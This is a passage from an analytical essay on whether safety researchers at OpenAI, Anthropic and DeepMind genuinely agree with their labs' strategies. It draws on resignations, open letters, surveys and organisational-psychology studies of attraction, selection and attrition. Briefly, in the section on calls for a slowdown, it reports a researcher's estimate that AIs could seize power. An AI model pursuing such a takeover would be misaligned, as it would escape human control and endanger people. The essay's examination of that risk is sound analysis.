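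Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic with serious reservations, thought employees had a real conflict of interest, because they could lose a lot of money if the company ever dropped out of the race for safety reasons. He planned to accept his shares for now and keep reconsidering. He also pointed out that paying staff entirely in cash wouldn't solve the problem, since someone who depends on a salary may not want to annoy their employer.

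### People who became more critical

Pressure to agree should push opinion towards the lab's strategy, so changes of mind in the other direction are informative. Kokotajlo believed in OpenAI's plan when he joined in 2022. By his account, his concerns began before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and the removal of the directors most focused on safety "sort of sealed the deal". He left in April 2024 and later regretted not leaving sooner. His colleagues, his pay and the months he had already spent there may have delayed his departure but didn't change his conclusion.

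Jacob Coxon changed his mind faster. He had worked at OpenAI on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, so he was not on the safety staff. Earlier in 2026 he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn't the Only One* (2026). He resigned in September, after four months, having decided that even Anthropic could not build superhuman AI responsibly without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown. He told Axios that he left before any of his shares vested, which would have taken six months, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

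Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He objected to the race itself, which he thought would force companies to cut corners later. At Anthropic he also learned how his colleagues saw the situation. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him as saying that people there talked about the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity". He said they understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to do it themselves.

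Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But he also said the company was trying its best, and he stayed, though he and Coxon had access to much of the same information. Coxon saw the urgency inside the company as a reason to stop, while someone who accepts Anthropic's strategy would see it as a reason to make sure that careful people reach superintelligence first. So inside information about risk may strengthen whichever view of the strategy a person already holds.

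These cases show that joining a lab doesn't always make people more supportive of it. They can't show how often staff become more or less supportive, because reporters are more likely to interview someone who resigns with a warning about human extinction than an employee who has become slightly more comfortable with the release schedule.

### Studies that followed newcomers

Organisational psychologists have tried to measure persuasion more systematically by surveying new employees when they arrive and again later. If the answers of those who stayed have changed, attrition cannot have caused the change. *A systematic review of temporal person-environment fit research* (Vleugels, Verbruggen and colleagues, 2022) covers 46 studies of how the match between people and their work changes over time.

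The best-known study, Chatman's *Matching People and Organizations* (1991), tracked 171 entry-level auditors at eight of the largest American accounting firms and compared their values with those of their firms. Recruits adjusted more quickly if their values already matched their firm's. Those whose firms worked most vigorously to teach them their ways, a process called socialisation, came to fit those firms' values better. Yet the average match across all recruits fell. Vleugels and colleagues give the sample as 122, so the before-and-after comparison seems to leave out some of the original recruits.

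De Cooman, De Gieter and colleagues (2009) tested socialisation and Schneider's model together in *Person–organization fit*, following 142 people for 24 months. Employees increasingly felt that they fitted their organisations, and the work values of those who stayed moved slightly towards those of the other members.

A third study suggests why people might feel they fit better without having changed much. In *Changes in person–organization fit*, Cooper-Thomas, van Vianen and Anderson (2004) surveyed newcomers on arrival and four months later, using a measure of values from Chatman's study. They distinguished perceived fit, how well people think they match the organisation, from actual fit, which researchers calculate by comparing people's values with the organisation's. Socialisation improved only perceived fit. The newcomers had kept their own values and changed their view of the organisation's.

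| Study | People in the repeated surveys | Interval | Average fit | Newcomers' own values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatman | 122 | Entry and a later survey | Fell | Closer to the firm's after vigorous socialisation |
| Cable and Parsons, 2001, in the review by Vleugels and colleagues | 101 | Three surveys | No change | Changed with some kinds of socialisation |
| Cooper-Thomas and colleagues | 105 | Four months | Fell | No change from socialisation |
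| De Cooman and colleagues | 142 | 24 months | Perceived fit rose | Small changes |

Because the evidence is mixed, Vleugels and colleagues consider it still unclear how socialisation changes fit. More recent research has not settled the question. The largest of the newer studies in their review, from 2020, surveyed 7,049 people three times, but it examined whether their interests suited their occupation, not whether they shared their employer's values. Other studies found that people's sense of fit can vary from week to week or even within a day, so part of any difference between two surveys may be noise.

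These results count against the strongest version of the persuasion view, that most newcomers join AI labs with mixed views and the company steadily wins them over. Average fit fell about as often as it rose, and socialisation worked best on people who already matched. If labs are similar, a newcomer who half believes in the strategy may become a firm supporter, while a convinced sceptic changes little. Chatman's well-matched recruits were also more satisfied with their jobs, which would give them less reason to leave. A lab could therefore strengthen its supporters' views while more of its sceptics leave.

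The most relevant finding may be that newcomers keep their values but revise their opinion of the organisation. This is compatible with persuasion, because a safety researcher can come to support a lab's strategy without changing her values. She only needs to decide that the company is more careful than she had thought, or that its competitors are worse. Achiam, for example, still wanted the public to have a say in AI after he changed his mind about releasing products. Studies of values could therefore miss a large change in a team's beliefs about strategy.

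There are other reasons to be careful with the comparison. Chatman's auditors were at the start of their careers and had probably never published an opinion on how their firm should be run. Many safety researchers have argued their views in public for years before they join, and have friends at other organisations who will notice if they change their position. That should make them harder to persuade. But beliefs about AI depend on facts that change quickly. A new model or a serious accident can give a researcher good reason to change her mind in a week, while few events at an accounting firm would make an auditor reconsider whether the firm should exist.

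### What stayers can't tell an outsider

Suppose 50 current safety staff all say they joined as sceptics and what they saw inside convinced them. An outsider still couldn't conclude that inside information tends to persuade people, because anyone it turned against the strategy may already have left.

Even a complete record of everyone's conclusions would leave the cause uncertain. A person who has given in to pressure doesn't usually experience it as pressure. She remembers the arguments that convinced her, which may be good ones, but she can't easily tell whether they would have convinced her at half the salary or among different friends. Bailey found out only because he could compare two versions of the same decision. Most employees can't, and their memory of what they used to think may have changed along with their opinions.

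Insiders often can't show outsiders the evidence that changed their minds, because it is confidential. An employee who says "you would agree if you could see what I've seen" may be right, but someone under pressure to defend the company could say the same thing just as sincerely.

A lab could test whether evidence or pressure changed its staff's minds by showing the same internal evidence to qualified outsiders with no financial interest in the lab. If the outsiders changed their minds as much as the staff had, the evidence would probably explain the change. If they remained unconvinced, pay or the influence of colleagues would be a more likely explanation. The outsiders would have to record their views beforehand, and the lab couldn't be allowed to pick only those likely to be sympathetic.

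Another test would compare people who joined a lab with people who had similar views but turned down an offer. If both groups became equally favourable to the lab over the next two years, something other than working there probably changed their minds. But the people who declined may also have been influenced by the lab. A participant in another online discussion estimated that more than half of the talent in AI safety works at frontier labs, and thought the labs' incentives strongly affected how hard the whole field thinks alignment is. If so, researchers who stayed outside have been hearing the labs' opinions too, and the comparison would understate persuasion inside the labs.

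## The view that staff agree less than they appear to

Exit, hiring and persuasion are all meant to explain why safety staff agree with their employers, so they matter only if staff do largely agree. Outsiders mostly know what staff have said in public, where managers and colleagues can hear them. Some staff may disagree with their lab's strategy but stay in their jobs and say nothing.

Nobody seems to have published an anonymous survey of safety staff at several labs on whether they think their employer's strategy is right. Such a survey could settle the matter. The available evidence comes from surveys on related questions, letters that many employees signed, and individuals who spoke up.

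### What surveys have asked

The best-known survey with separate results for lab employees dates from spring 2023. Jonas Schuett, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, described it in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. They invited 92 experts from AGI labs, universities and civil society, and 51 replied, about half of them from labs. Respondents rated their agreement with 50 statements about what labs should do, such as commissioning outside audits or pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each statement, and those from labs tended to agree more strongly than the others.

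Lab employees who agreed with the statements in Schuett and colleagues' survey may still disagree with their employers. For example, an employee who thinks labs should let outsiders audit their models may work for a lab that doesn't. Schuett and colleagues also chose leading experts, not a random sample, and did not report safety staff separately from other lab employees. Even a random sample of 25 people would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

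In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, came closer to surveying only safety researchers. He sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, some of them at OpenAI, and 44 answered. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. But Bensinger asked only about the danger, so someone who answered 30% might have thought OpenAI was either the best hope of avoiding it or a large part of the problem.

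Bigger surveys mix lab employees with academics. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 poll of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. Neither question was about a company's strategy.

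The labs could ask their safety staff what they think of the company's strategy. In 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how using Claude had changed their work, and published the results. No lab appears to have published survey results on what its safety staff think of its strategy.

### The letter that almost everyone at OpenAI signed

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees held something close to a public vote on their leaders. Three days after the board dismissed Sam Altman, they began signing a letter to warn the directors that they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. About 738 of roughly 770 employees (96%) eventually signed.

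Several senior people who supported the demand left the following year. Ilya Sutskever and Lilian Weng had signed it, and Jan Leike had said publicly that the board should resign. When Leike resigned six months later, he described a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders, which may already have begun when he took their side against the board.

Sutskever's signature is the strangest, because he had voted as a director to dismiss Altman. Within days he said he regretted the vote. In testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, made public in 2025, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had sent to other directors before the vote, in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. An outsider who had only the letter would have counted him among Altman's supporters.

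He could still have signed sincerely. By that Monday the practical choice was between Altman's return and the possible collapse of the company, and a person who distrusted Altman might have preferred his return. A safety researcher might also have thought moving the whole staff to Microsoft would make AI development less careful. The letter recorded what employees wanted the board to do that week, and most of them did not know why the board had acted.

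They also had reasons to sign unrelated to their opinion of Altman. Employees expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal might have fallen through without him. Business Insider reported the next month that some staff had felt pressure to sign. Colleagues could see from the list who had not signed.

The 32 or so people who didn't sign give a rough idea of how much disagreement the pressure could have hidden. Suppose they all opposed the letter. If half of its opponents refused to sign, there were 64 opponents, about 8% of the staff. If only one in five refused, there were 160, or 21%. If one in twenty refused, there were 640, and 83% of the company privately opposed a letter that 96% signed. That last case is far-fetched, but an outsider couldn't rule it out from the signatures alone. They would also need some idea of how hard it was to refuse.

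### Fear in private and in public

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In his resignation post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press. He added, "I hear the same people express fear privately."

Evan Hubinger replied publicly the next day that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10%, admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and said the company was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem. In a follow-up that HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reproduces, he said he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence that arises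 when AI systems improve themselves, and said this self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

Two more of the company's safety researchers supported Coxon. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing AI systems, stressed that he was not writing on Anthropic's behalf, but wrote that in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, and senior people also soften their language for reporters, outsiders have been underestimating how concerned the labs' leaders are.

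However, this fear was already public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that prominent people in AI have given similar estimates for years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Hubinger's follow-up referred readers to the company's own risk report. His main additions were bluntness and the admission that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence.

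Some people suspected the opposite, that staff exaggerate their fear in public. They thought Hubinger's post was marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and warning that its product might end the world implies that the product is very powerful. This theory doesn't fit Coxon well, since he had given up his Anthropic shares by leaving early, although Axios reports that he still owned part of OpenAI. Axios' reporters also say they talked with dozens of people inside the two companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened. These people weren't a random sample, but fears shared in private conversations seem less likely to be marketing.

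Even if Coxon is right that many senior staff are more afraid than they admit, they may still support their company's strategy. In a radio interview transcribed in WYSO's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), Coxon compared superintelligence to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*. In this comparison, a company sees a rival carrying the ring, decides that nobody can stop it, and concludes that it must get there first and do so safely. Hidden fear could strengthen support for lab strategy among people who reason this way.

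Coxon also wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", as Nolan reports, whereas Anthropic's staff understood them. He told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pressing on. So he attributes Anthropic's consensus partly to a shared belief about competitors. An employee who doubted that belief would have much less reason to support the strategy, even if she feared AI just as much.

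Hubinger said little about why he stays. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reads his reply as accepting the argument about competitors that Coxon could no longer work under. That is plausible, but it is her inference. The closest Hubinger came to giving a reason was saying he believes Anthropic is trying its best. Marks was more explicit, saying he works there because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely. Ruth, the invented researcher who thinks her lab is making matters worse, could give the same reason.

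### When dissenters speak, leave or keep quiet

The economist Albert Hirschman described such choices in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. A member who thinks an organisation is getting worse can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives them more time to complain. Voice is more attractive when members would lose a lot by leaving and when leaders are likely to listen, partly because they fear losing the person complaining.

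Hirschman noticed that when leaving is easy, the members who care most about quality are often the first to go, so the organisation loses the people who would have argued hardest for improvement. Safety researchers can usually find other work, but their unvested shares make leaving expensive. A researcher who expects complaints to achieve nothing and can't afford to resign has a good reason to keep quiet.

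Leaving an organisation does not always protect a person from the harm it causes. Hirschman gave the example of parents who move their child out of a poor public school but still have to live in a society with poor public schools. Similarly, a researcher who thinks her lab may cause a catastrophe will be just as exposed to it after she resigns. She may therefore keep campaigning from outside, as Coxon has, or stay because she thinks the lab would be worse without her. Hirschman saw a danger in staying for that reason, because the worse an organisation behaves, the more important it seems to stay.

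He had in mind American officials who privately doubted the Vietnam War but did not resign. Drawing on an account by James Thomson, a former official, he wrote that the government gave its doubters a recognised role as in-house dissenters. They could feel they had done their duty by objecting, while their colleagues found the objections predictable and easy to discount. Something like this could happen to a safety team if everyone at the lab expects its members to worry, and the leaders could then listen politely and release the model anyway.

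Outsiders also see little of the disagreement that staff voice inside a company. Staff who can object in meetings and sometimes win have less need to go to the press. So a lab whose staff argue freely in private could look as united to a journalist as one whose staff are afraid to argue.

The resignations of 2026 show that staff who leave or speak out can hold very different opinions. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left in February to pursue poetry. According to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity*, his resignation letter said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that the organisation faced pressure to set aside what matters most. He also wrote that the "world is in peril", but from a series of connected crises and not from AI alone. His letter is good evidence that he was unhappy with something at Anthropic, but weak evidence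 that he thought the company should stop building advanced models.

Bilal Chughtai, who worked on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, announced his resignation in mid-September. In a post quoted by Asianet Newsable, he wrote that "AI has the potential to kill us all" and that AI systems were improving much faster than methods of aligning them. He wanted the companies to coordinate and end what he called a "manic race". DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had just endorsed an essay in which Amodei proposed slowing AI development, partly through coordination between companies. So Chughtai and Hassabis seemed to want something similar, though they may have disagreed about whether a safety researcher should keep working at a lab until it happens.

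Alex Turner, another DeepMind safety researcher, left over the company's contract with the American military, which he said lacked binding restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He told Shapira, in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, that people well known inside Google for caring about the ethics of AI "largely didn't act". They may have approved of the contract, objected privately, or disagreed and done nothing. An outsider would find it even harder to tell which than Turner, who had worked alongside some of them.

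David Robinson did not leave OpenAI mainly out of fear of extinction. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi says Robinson's concerns are more ordinary.

| Person | Belief about the danger | View of the employer | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Sincere about safety, but acting irresponsibly by racing | Left and spoke publicly |
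| Hubinger | More than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years | Trying its best, without a plan for superintelligence | Stayed and spoke publicly |
| Marks | AI could cause extinction, perhaps within a few years | Driven by commercial incentives and fear of competitors, like other developers | Stayed and spoke publicly |
| Sharma | The world is in peril, and not only from AI | Under pressure to set aside what matters most | Left and spoke publicly |
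| Chughtai | AI could kill everyone | Caught in a race that companies should end together | Left and spoke publicly |
| Turner | About a 25% chance of catastrophe, with alignment research going better than expected | Wrong to sign the military contract | Left and spoke publicly |
| Robinson | Little concern about extinction | Relies on a method that guarantees periodic failures | Left and spoke publicly |

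Among these seven people, fear of extinction does not reliably indicate disagreement with the employer. Hubinger is more worried about extinction than Robinson, yet Robinson resigned and Hubinger didn't. The table also omits everyone who stayed and kept quiet, the group most relevant to the view that staff agree less than they appear to.

### A petition that the companies supported

Many more employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published in July 2026 that asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed at the start, and the total later reached 1,386. Marks, who signed, said that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down" to work out how to build AI more safely, and that the letter was meant to express this.

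Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so their employees who signed it were agreeing with their employers. The signatories included co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who help decide those companies' strategies. More than a thousand employees signed, which could be mistaken for an objection to their own companies' strategy.

A supporter of lab strategy could sign sincerely, and so could an opponent who thinks her company should not be building such systems at all but would welcome anything that slows the race. Suppose a company's staff are evenly divided, and 60% of opponents and 40% of supporters sign. Opponents then make up 60% of the signatories, so learning that an employee signed should raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that the employee opposes the strategy from 50% to only 60%.

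Employees may also have felt pressure to sign, rather than the usual pressure not to. When a company endorses a petition, signing is a way to show loyalty, and some people may have signed because their managers had. Others may have refused because they wanted a much stronger demand. The letter was open to all employees, so the total doesn't show how many safety staff signed. The 394 signatories from OpenAI were a small part of a workforce of several thousand, but silence from the rest isn't evidence that they wanted to go faster.

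By the autumn, people at the top of the industry were calling for a slowdown. Amodei did so in September, and Altman backed parts of his proposal. Pachocki favoured both voluntary steps and binding rules for every company. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had joined its foundation's board that month, went further in a series of lectures. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports that, speaking only for himself, he thought the world should probably slow down now. He put the chance of AIs seizing power at about even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

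A survey that asked safety staff whether AI development should slow down would show little about whether they support their employer, because most leaders of the main labs would also say yes. A better question is whether the employee's own company should slow down even if its competitors do not. Someone who says yes rejects the central argument for lab strategy, that careful developers have to stay among the leaders. People could sign "Pacing the Frontier" without answering this question.

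### How many people visible critics represent

Coxon's post received more than 100 million views within days. Leike's 2024 post had received 6.1 million, and Sharma's roughly 1 million in its first two days, by Lichtenberg's count. Yet each case involved only one resignation. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon reached a public already angry with the industry about data centres and electricity bills. The number of views reflects public interest, not how many of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him.

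Publicity can still change how many colleagues say so. thezvi describes Coxon as the tipping point of a "preference cascade", in which people who see others speak first reveal opinions they had been hiding. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out how such chain reactions behave, and the economist Timur Kuran later used similar reasoning to explain why people conceal their political views and then suddenly reveal them.

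Suppose 12 people on a safety team of 30 privately oppose the lab's strategy. One will speak up alone, another will speak once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to the twelfth, who needs eleven others to go first. All 12 end up speaking. But if the person who needed one colleague to go first needs two instead, only the first dissenter speaks. That dissenter looks like an eccentric to an outsider, even though 11 colleagues still privately oppose the strategy too.

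A run of public criticism can also exaggerate disagreement. Lichtenberg discusses information cascades, in which people stop relying on their own judgement and copy others because so many seem to agree already. An employee might call for a slowdown because respected colleagues have just done so, without having thought much about it. One way to check whether someone reached a view independently is to look at what they said before the publicity began. Hubinger, for example, had already argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the hardest part of alignment was still to come. Most of the people who signed a letter or posted a reply in 2026 have no such record.

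Visible critics are probably not typical of their colleagues either. Hubinger and Marks both lead teams, and a senior researcher with a public reputation risks less by annoying an employer than a new recruit does. If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, the people most able to speak are also the most worried, so the average employee may be less worried. thezvi reports something similar at Anthropic. He thought its technical staff had an unusually strong sense of responsibility, but he had also met employees who expected to "muddle through" because their company was better run than its rivals.

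The number of named critics is small. Nine safety staff spoke up in 2026 while employed or on leaving: Hubinger, Marks and Benton at Anthropic; Korbak, Wang, Balesni and Robinson at OpenAI; and Chughtai and Turner at DeepMind. Including Sharma, there are ten. If the three companies had 500 safety staff between them (an invented figure), that would be 2%. Several of the ten did not reject their employer's strategy. Defenders of the labs can reasonably reply that a handful of people account for most of the visible dissent, and that most of their colleagues may be content.

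But the small number of critics is no better evidence that the rest are content than the 96% signing rate for the 2023 letter was evidence that staff supported Altman. Nobody knows what the other 490 would say anonymously, so the share who disagree could be almost anything, as with the leavers whose opinions nobody recorded. The named critics prove that some safety staff can be very frightened, or openly unhappy with their company, without resigning, but they don't show whether 10 or 200 of the silent majority feel the same way.

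The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni makes staff silence from October 2026 onwards harder to interpret, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. In the earlier example, 12 people on a team of 30 privately oppose the lab's strategy, and all of them would speak if the first one did. If the lab dismisses that first person before anyone has spoken, 18 of the remaining 29 agree with the strategy, so real agreement rises from 60% to 62%. The other 11 opponents stay quiet because none of them will speak up alone. An outsider who listens only to public statements then hears 100% agreement, rather than the 60% they would have heard if the first opponent had spoken and the others had followed.

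## Whether organisations in general grow more alike

An outsider who can't survey a lab's safety staff might rely on what usually happens in other organisations. If they normally become more uniform as misfits leave and people like the remaining staff replace them, it would be reasonable to expect the same at OpenAI or Anthropic, even with little evidence about either company.

Schneider's model is famous, but few researchers have tested it. Van Iddekinge and colleagues reviewed more than 6,000 articles that cite the model and found 321 that based a hypothesis on it, of which only 77 tested any part of the model. Most of the 321 applied it to individuals, teams or occupations, although Schneider meant it as a theory of whole organisations. Only one published study directly tested his central claim, the homogeneity hypothesis.

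Hirota reports a result from that study without naming the study. Variance within firms fell in 42.5% of cases and rose in 57.5%. Those percentages require at least 40 comparisons, with 17 falls and 23 rises. If there were only 40, and rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 43% of the time. On those figures, firms showed no general tendency to become more or less uniform.

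The study is probably *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* by Oh, Han and colleagues (2018). According to Fox School of Business' *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?*, it was the first to examine how similar employees' personalities become within a firm over time. Oh and colleagues followed employees of three South Korean companies, in manufacturing, banking and pharmaceuticals. They measured five broad traits (extraversion, conscientiousness, openness, agreeableness and neuroticism) and estimated how much each stage of Schneider's cycle contributed to the similarity.

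Selection did the most to make people within a firm alike, while attraction did the most to make firms differ. Employees of the same firm became more similar mainly in extraversion, and firms became more different mainly in neuroticism.

These conclusions seem to conflict with Hirota's percentages, especially as In-Sue Oh told the Fox School that people in an organisation become more homogeneous. Both could be right. Variance in extraversion might have fallen while variance in other traits rose, and a few large falls can outweigh many small rises, which a simple count would not show. Oh and colleagues also say they use "homogeneity" in a relative sense, because they wanted to know which stages and traits contributed more than others. Selection could therefore be the strongest of three fairly weak influences.

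If the same pattern held at AI labs, hiring decisions would do more than resignations to produce agreement inside each lab, and differences between OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff would come mostly from who applied. That would fit what is known about Anthropic's early recruits. But a finding about extraversion at a Korean bank may well not apply to beliefs about AI at a company in San Francisco.

### Firms that differ and firms that grow more uniform

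Most earlier researchers ran an easier test, collecting personality scores at a single date from employees of several organisations and checking whether coworkers resembled one another more than they resembled people elsewhere. Schneider and his colleagues did this in 1998, and Oh and colleagues cite other examples from 1991 to 2015. These researchers generally found that coworkers were more alike.

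That finding shows that firms differ from one another, not that any of them has become more uniform. Suppose the average extraversion score is 40 at one firm and 60 at another, with a standard deviation of 10 at each. Half of the total variance then lies between the two firms. Ten years later the averages are 30 and 70, and the standard deviation at each firm has grown to 15. Extraversion now varies more within each firm, but 64% of the variance lies between them, so the usual test would appear to support Schneider more strongly.

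A survey at one date can't show when the difference arose either. Oh and colleagues point out that firms may differ from the beginning because their founders preferred different kinds of people. Two such firms could each keep the same mix of people for decades and still pass the test every year.

The same mistake would be easy to make with AI labs. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes of AI better. A poll might confirm that the two staffs see the danger differently, but that difference could date from 2021, when people who had left OpenAI after a dispute founded Anthropic. The poll wouldn't show whether either company's staff had become more uniform since.

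### Who accepts an offer and who leaves

Other researchers have tested one stage at a time. Bretz and colleagues examined attraction in an experiment with 211 university students, most close to graduating. Each student watched two five-minute videos in which a job applicant questioned an interviewer about a company. One company paid and promoted people for individual performance, while the other offered profit-sharing, job rotation and long-term employment. The students then received imaginary offers from both companies and had to accept one.

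If people choose employers that suit their personalities, competitive students should have preferred the first company and cooperative students the second. But the 116 who chose the first company were very like the 95 who chose the second. Bretz and colleagues measured fourteen psychological needs, and the two groups differed noticeably only in their need for achievement. That difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation and fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A formula that used all fourteen needs predicted 60% of the choices correctly, compared with 55% for guessing that everyone chose the more popular company.

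The experiment may be weak evidence of how people choose between AI labs. Most of the students had never held a full-time job, and the companies differed mainly in how they rewarded people. A safety researcher with an offer from Anthropic has probably been reading about the company for years, and has to decide whether it should be building its product at all. People's answers to that question may affect where they choose to work, even if bonus schemes hardly do.

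Two of the same researchers, Bretz and Dreher (1990), then studied attrition in *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis*. They used the records of a multinational oil company that had given personality tests to 529 managers, professionals and technical staff it hired between 1964 and 1966. Fifteen years later, 174 of them still worked there. The company had dismissed few of the others, so most had left by choice.

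Bretz and Dreher compared the whole intake with the people who remained after each of three waves of departures. They found no significant change in the average or the variance of any of the ten traits, and concluded that personality had little or nothing to do with who stayed. They also calculated that their sample was large enough to detect almost any effect.

However, their method made an effect harder to find. All four of the groups they compared included the same 174 stayers, so the groups were bound to look alike. The averages in their table allow a direct comparison of stayers with leavers. On nine of the ten traits, the differences are small or uncertain. On the tenth, a scale from critical and fault-finding to cooperative and tolerant, the stayers averaged 22.6 and the leavers 21.2. By chance alone, only about one in 50 such studies would find a gap that large on any of the ten traits.

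So the oil company probably lost its fault-finders a little faster than its more tolerant employees, but the effect was small. A randomly chosen stayer would be more tolerant than a randomly chosen leaver about 58% of the time. Although two-thirds of the original intake had left, the variance among stayers was only about 4% lower than in the full intake, on average across all ten traits.

Bretz and Dreher suggested that researchers study attitudes, values and interests instead, because an employer and an employee can share these in a way they can't share a temperament. An employee's opinion of the company's strategy seems to be the kind of trait they meant.

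In *Some Differences Make a Difference*, Jackson, Brett and colleagues (1991) found more evidence of selective exit. They studied the top management teams of 93 American bank holding companies from 1985 to 1988, using facts such as each executive's age, education, military service and experience in other industries. Colleagues can't persuade someone to change their age or college degree, so persuasion could not explain the results.

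Of the 625 executives on these teams in 1985, 35% had left three years later. Those who differed from their teammates were more likely to leave, particularly if they had a different level of education, had studied a different subject or had worked outside finance. But after allowing for age, these differences explained only 4% of the variation in who left. If half the executives were similar to their teammates and half were dissimilar, a 4% effect would mean that about 26% of the similar half and 44% of the dissimilar half left. The similar executives would then be about 1.3 times as likely to stay for the three years. If supporters on an evenly divided safety team left at the lower rate and dissenters at the higher one, agreement would rise from 50% to 57%.

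Whole teams showed a stronger pattern. The variety of backgrounds on a team explained 22% of the variation in how fast teams lost members, although with seven measures and only 93 teams, chance alone would explain about 8%. Jackson and colleagues note that a mixed team might lose more people because its differences make everyone uncomfortable, including the majority. In that case supporters and dissenters would leave at the same rate, and a divided safety team could lose many members while its balance of opinion stayed the same.

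Jackson and colleagues also found that junior team members who resembled their seniors were no more likely to be promoted, though promotions were too rare for a firm conclusion. Teams that filled more of their vacancies from inside the bank ended up more alike in age, field of study and experience. This would matter at a lab like OpenAI, which has promoted insiders to lead its safety work. But teams whose members were already alike may have preferred insiders.

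A person's occupation may also affect who fits in. Schaubroeck, Ganster and Jones (1998), in *Organization and Occupation Influences in the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Process*, asked 681 people at five organisations whether they intended to leave, which is a weaker measure than whether they did. The overall pattern agreed with Schneider, but the right occupation could make up for a poor match between someone's personality and the organisation. At an AI lab, a gloomy view of the technology might make life difficult for a salesperson but count in favour of a safety researcher. If so, safety staff could be under less pressure to leave over their opinions than other employees who share them.

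### Executives whose politics differ from their team's

Political allegiance is a closer stand-in for beliefs than personality or education, because people hold it with conviction, it affects how they get on with colleagues, and it can change. *The Political Polarization of Corporate America* (Fos, Kempf and Tsoutsoura, 2022) used voter registration records to identify the party of top executives at about 1,500 large American companies between 2008 and 2022. Executives whose party differed from that of most of their team were more likely to leave, and new executives increasingly shared the majority's party.

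Even so, the average team did not necessarily become more uniform. Over the same period, the pool of executives shifted towards the Democrats, which by itself would have made teams more mixed. Fos and colleagues estimate that sorting offset 74% of that effect. Suppose the shift alone would have reduced the chance that two teammates share a party from 60% to 50%. Sorting at that strength would have kept it at about 57%, much higher than if companies had chosen executives without regard to party, but still slightly lower than before.

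The same could happen at a lab. If AI safety researchers everywhere became more doubtful about building frontier models, a lab could lose its strongest critics, hire the least doubtful applicants, and still have more dissent than a few years earlier. An outsider who saw dissent grow might conclude that the lab wasn't sorting its staff.

Executives also sorted by party among companies in the same region and industry, so differences between, for example, Texas oil firms and California technology firms don't fully explain the pattern. Fos and colleagues found that when chief executives with mismatched politics left, they were more likely to have been forced out. Boards rarely say that politics was the reason, and OpenAI likewise denied that it dismissed its three critics for speaking out. Researchers with records from many companies can detect such a pattern even when no single case proves it,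 but there are too few AI labs and dismissals to do this for safety staff yet.

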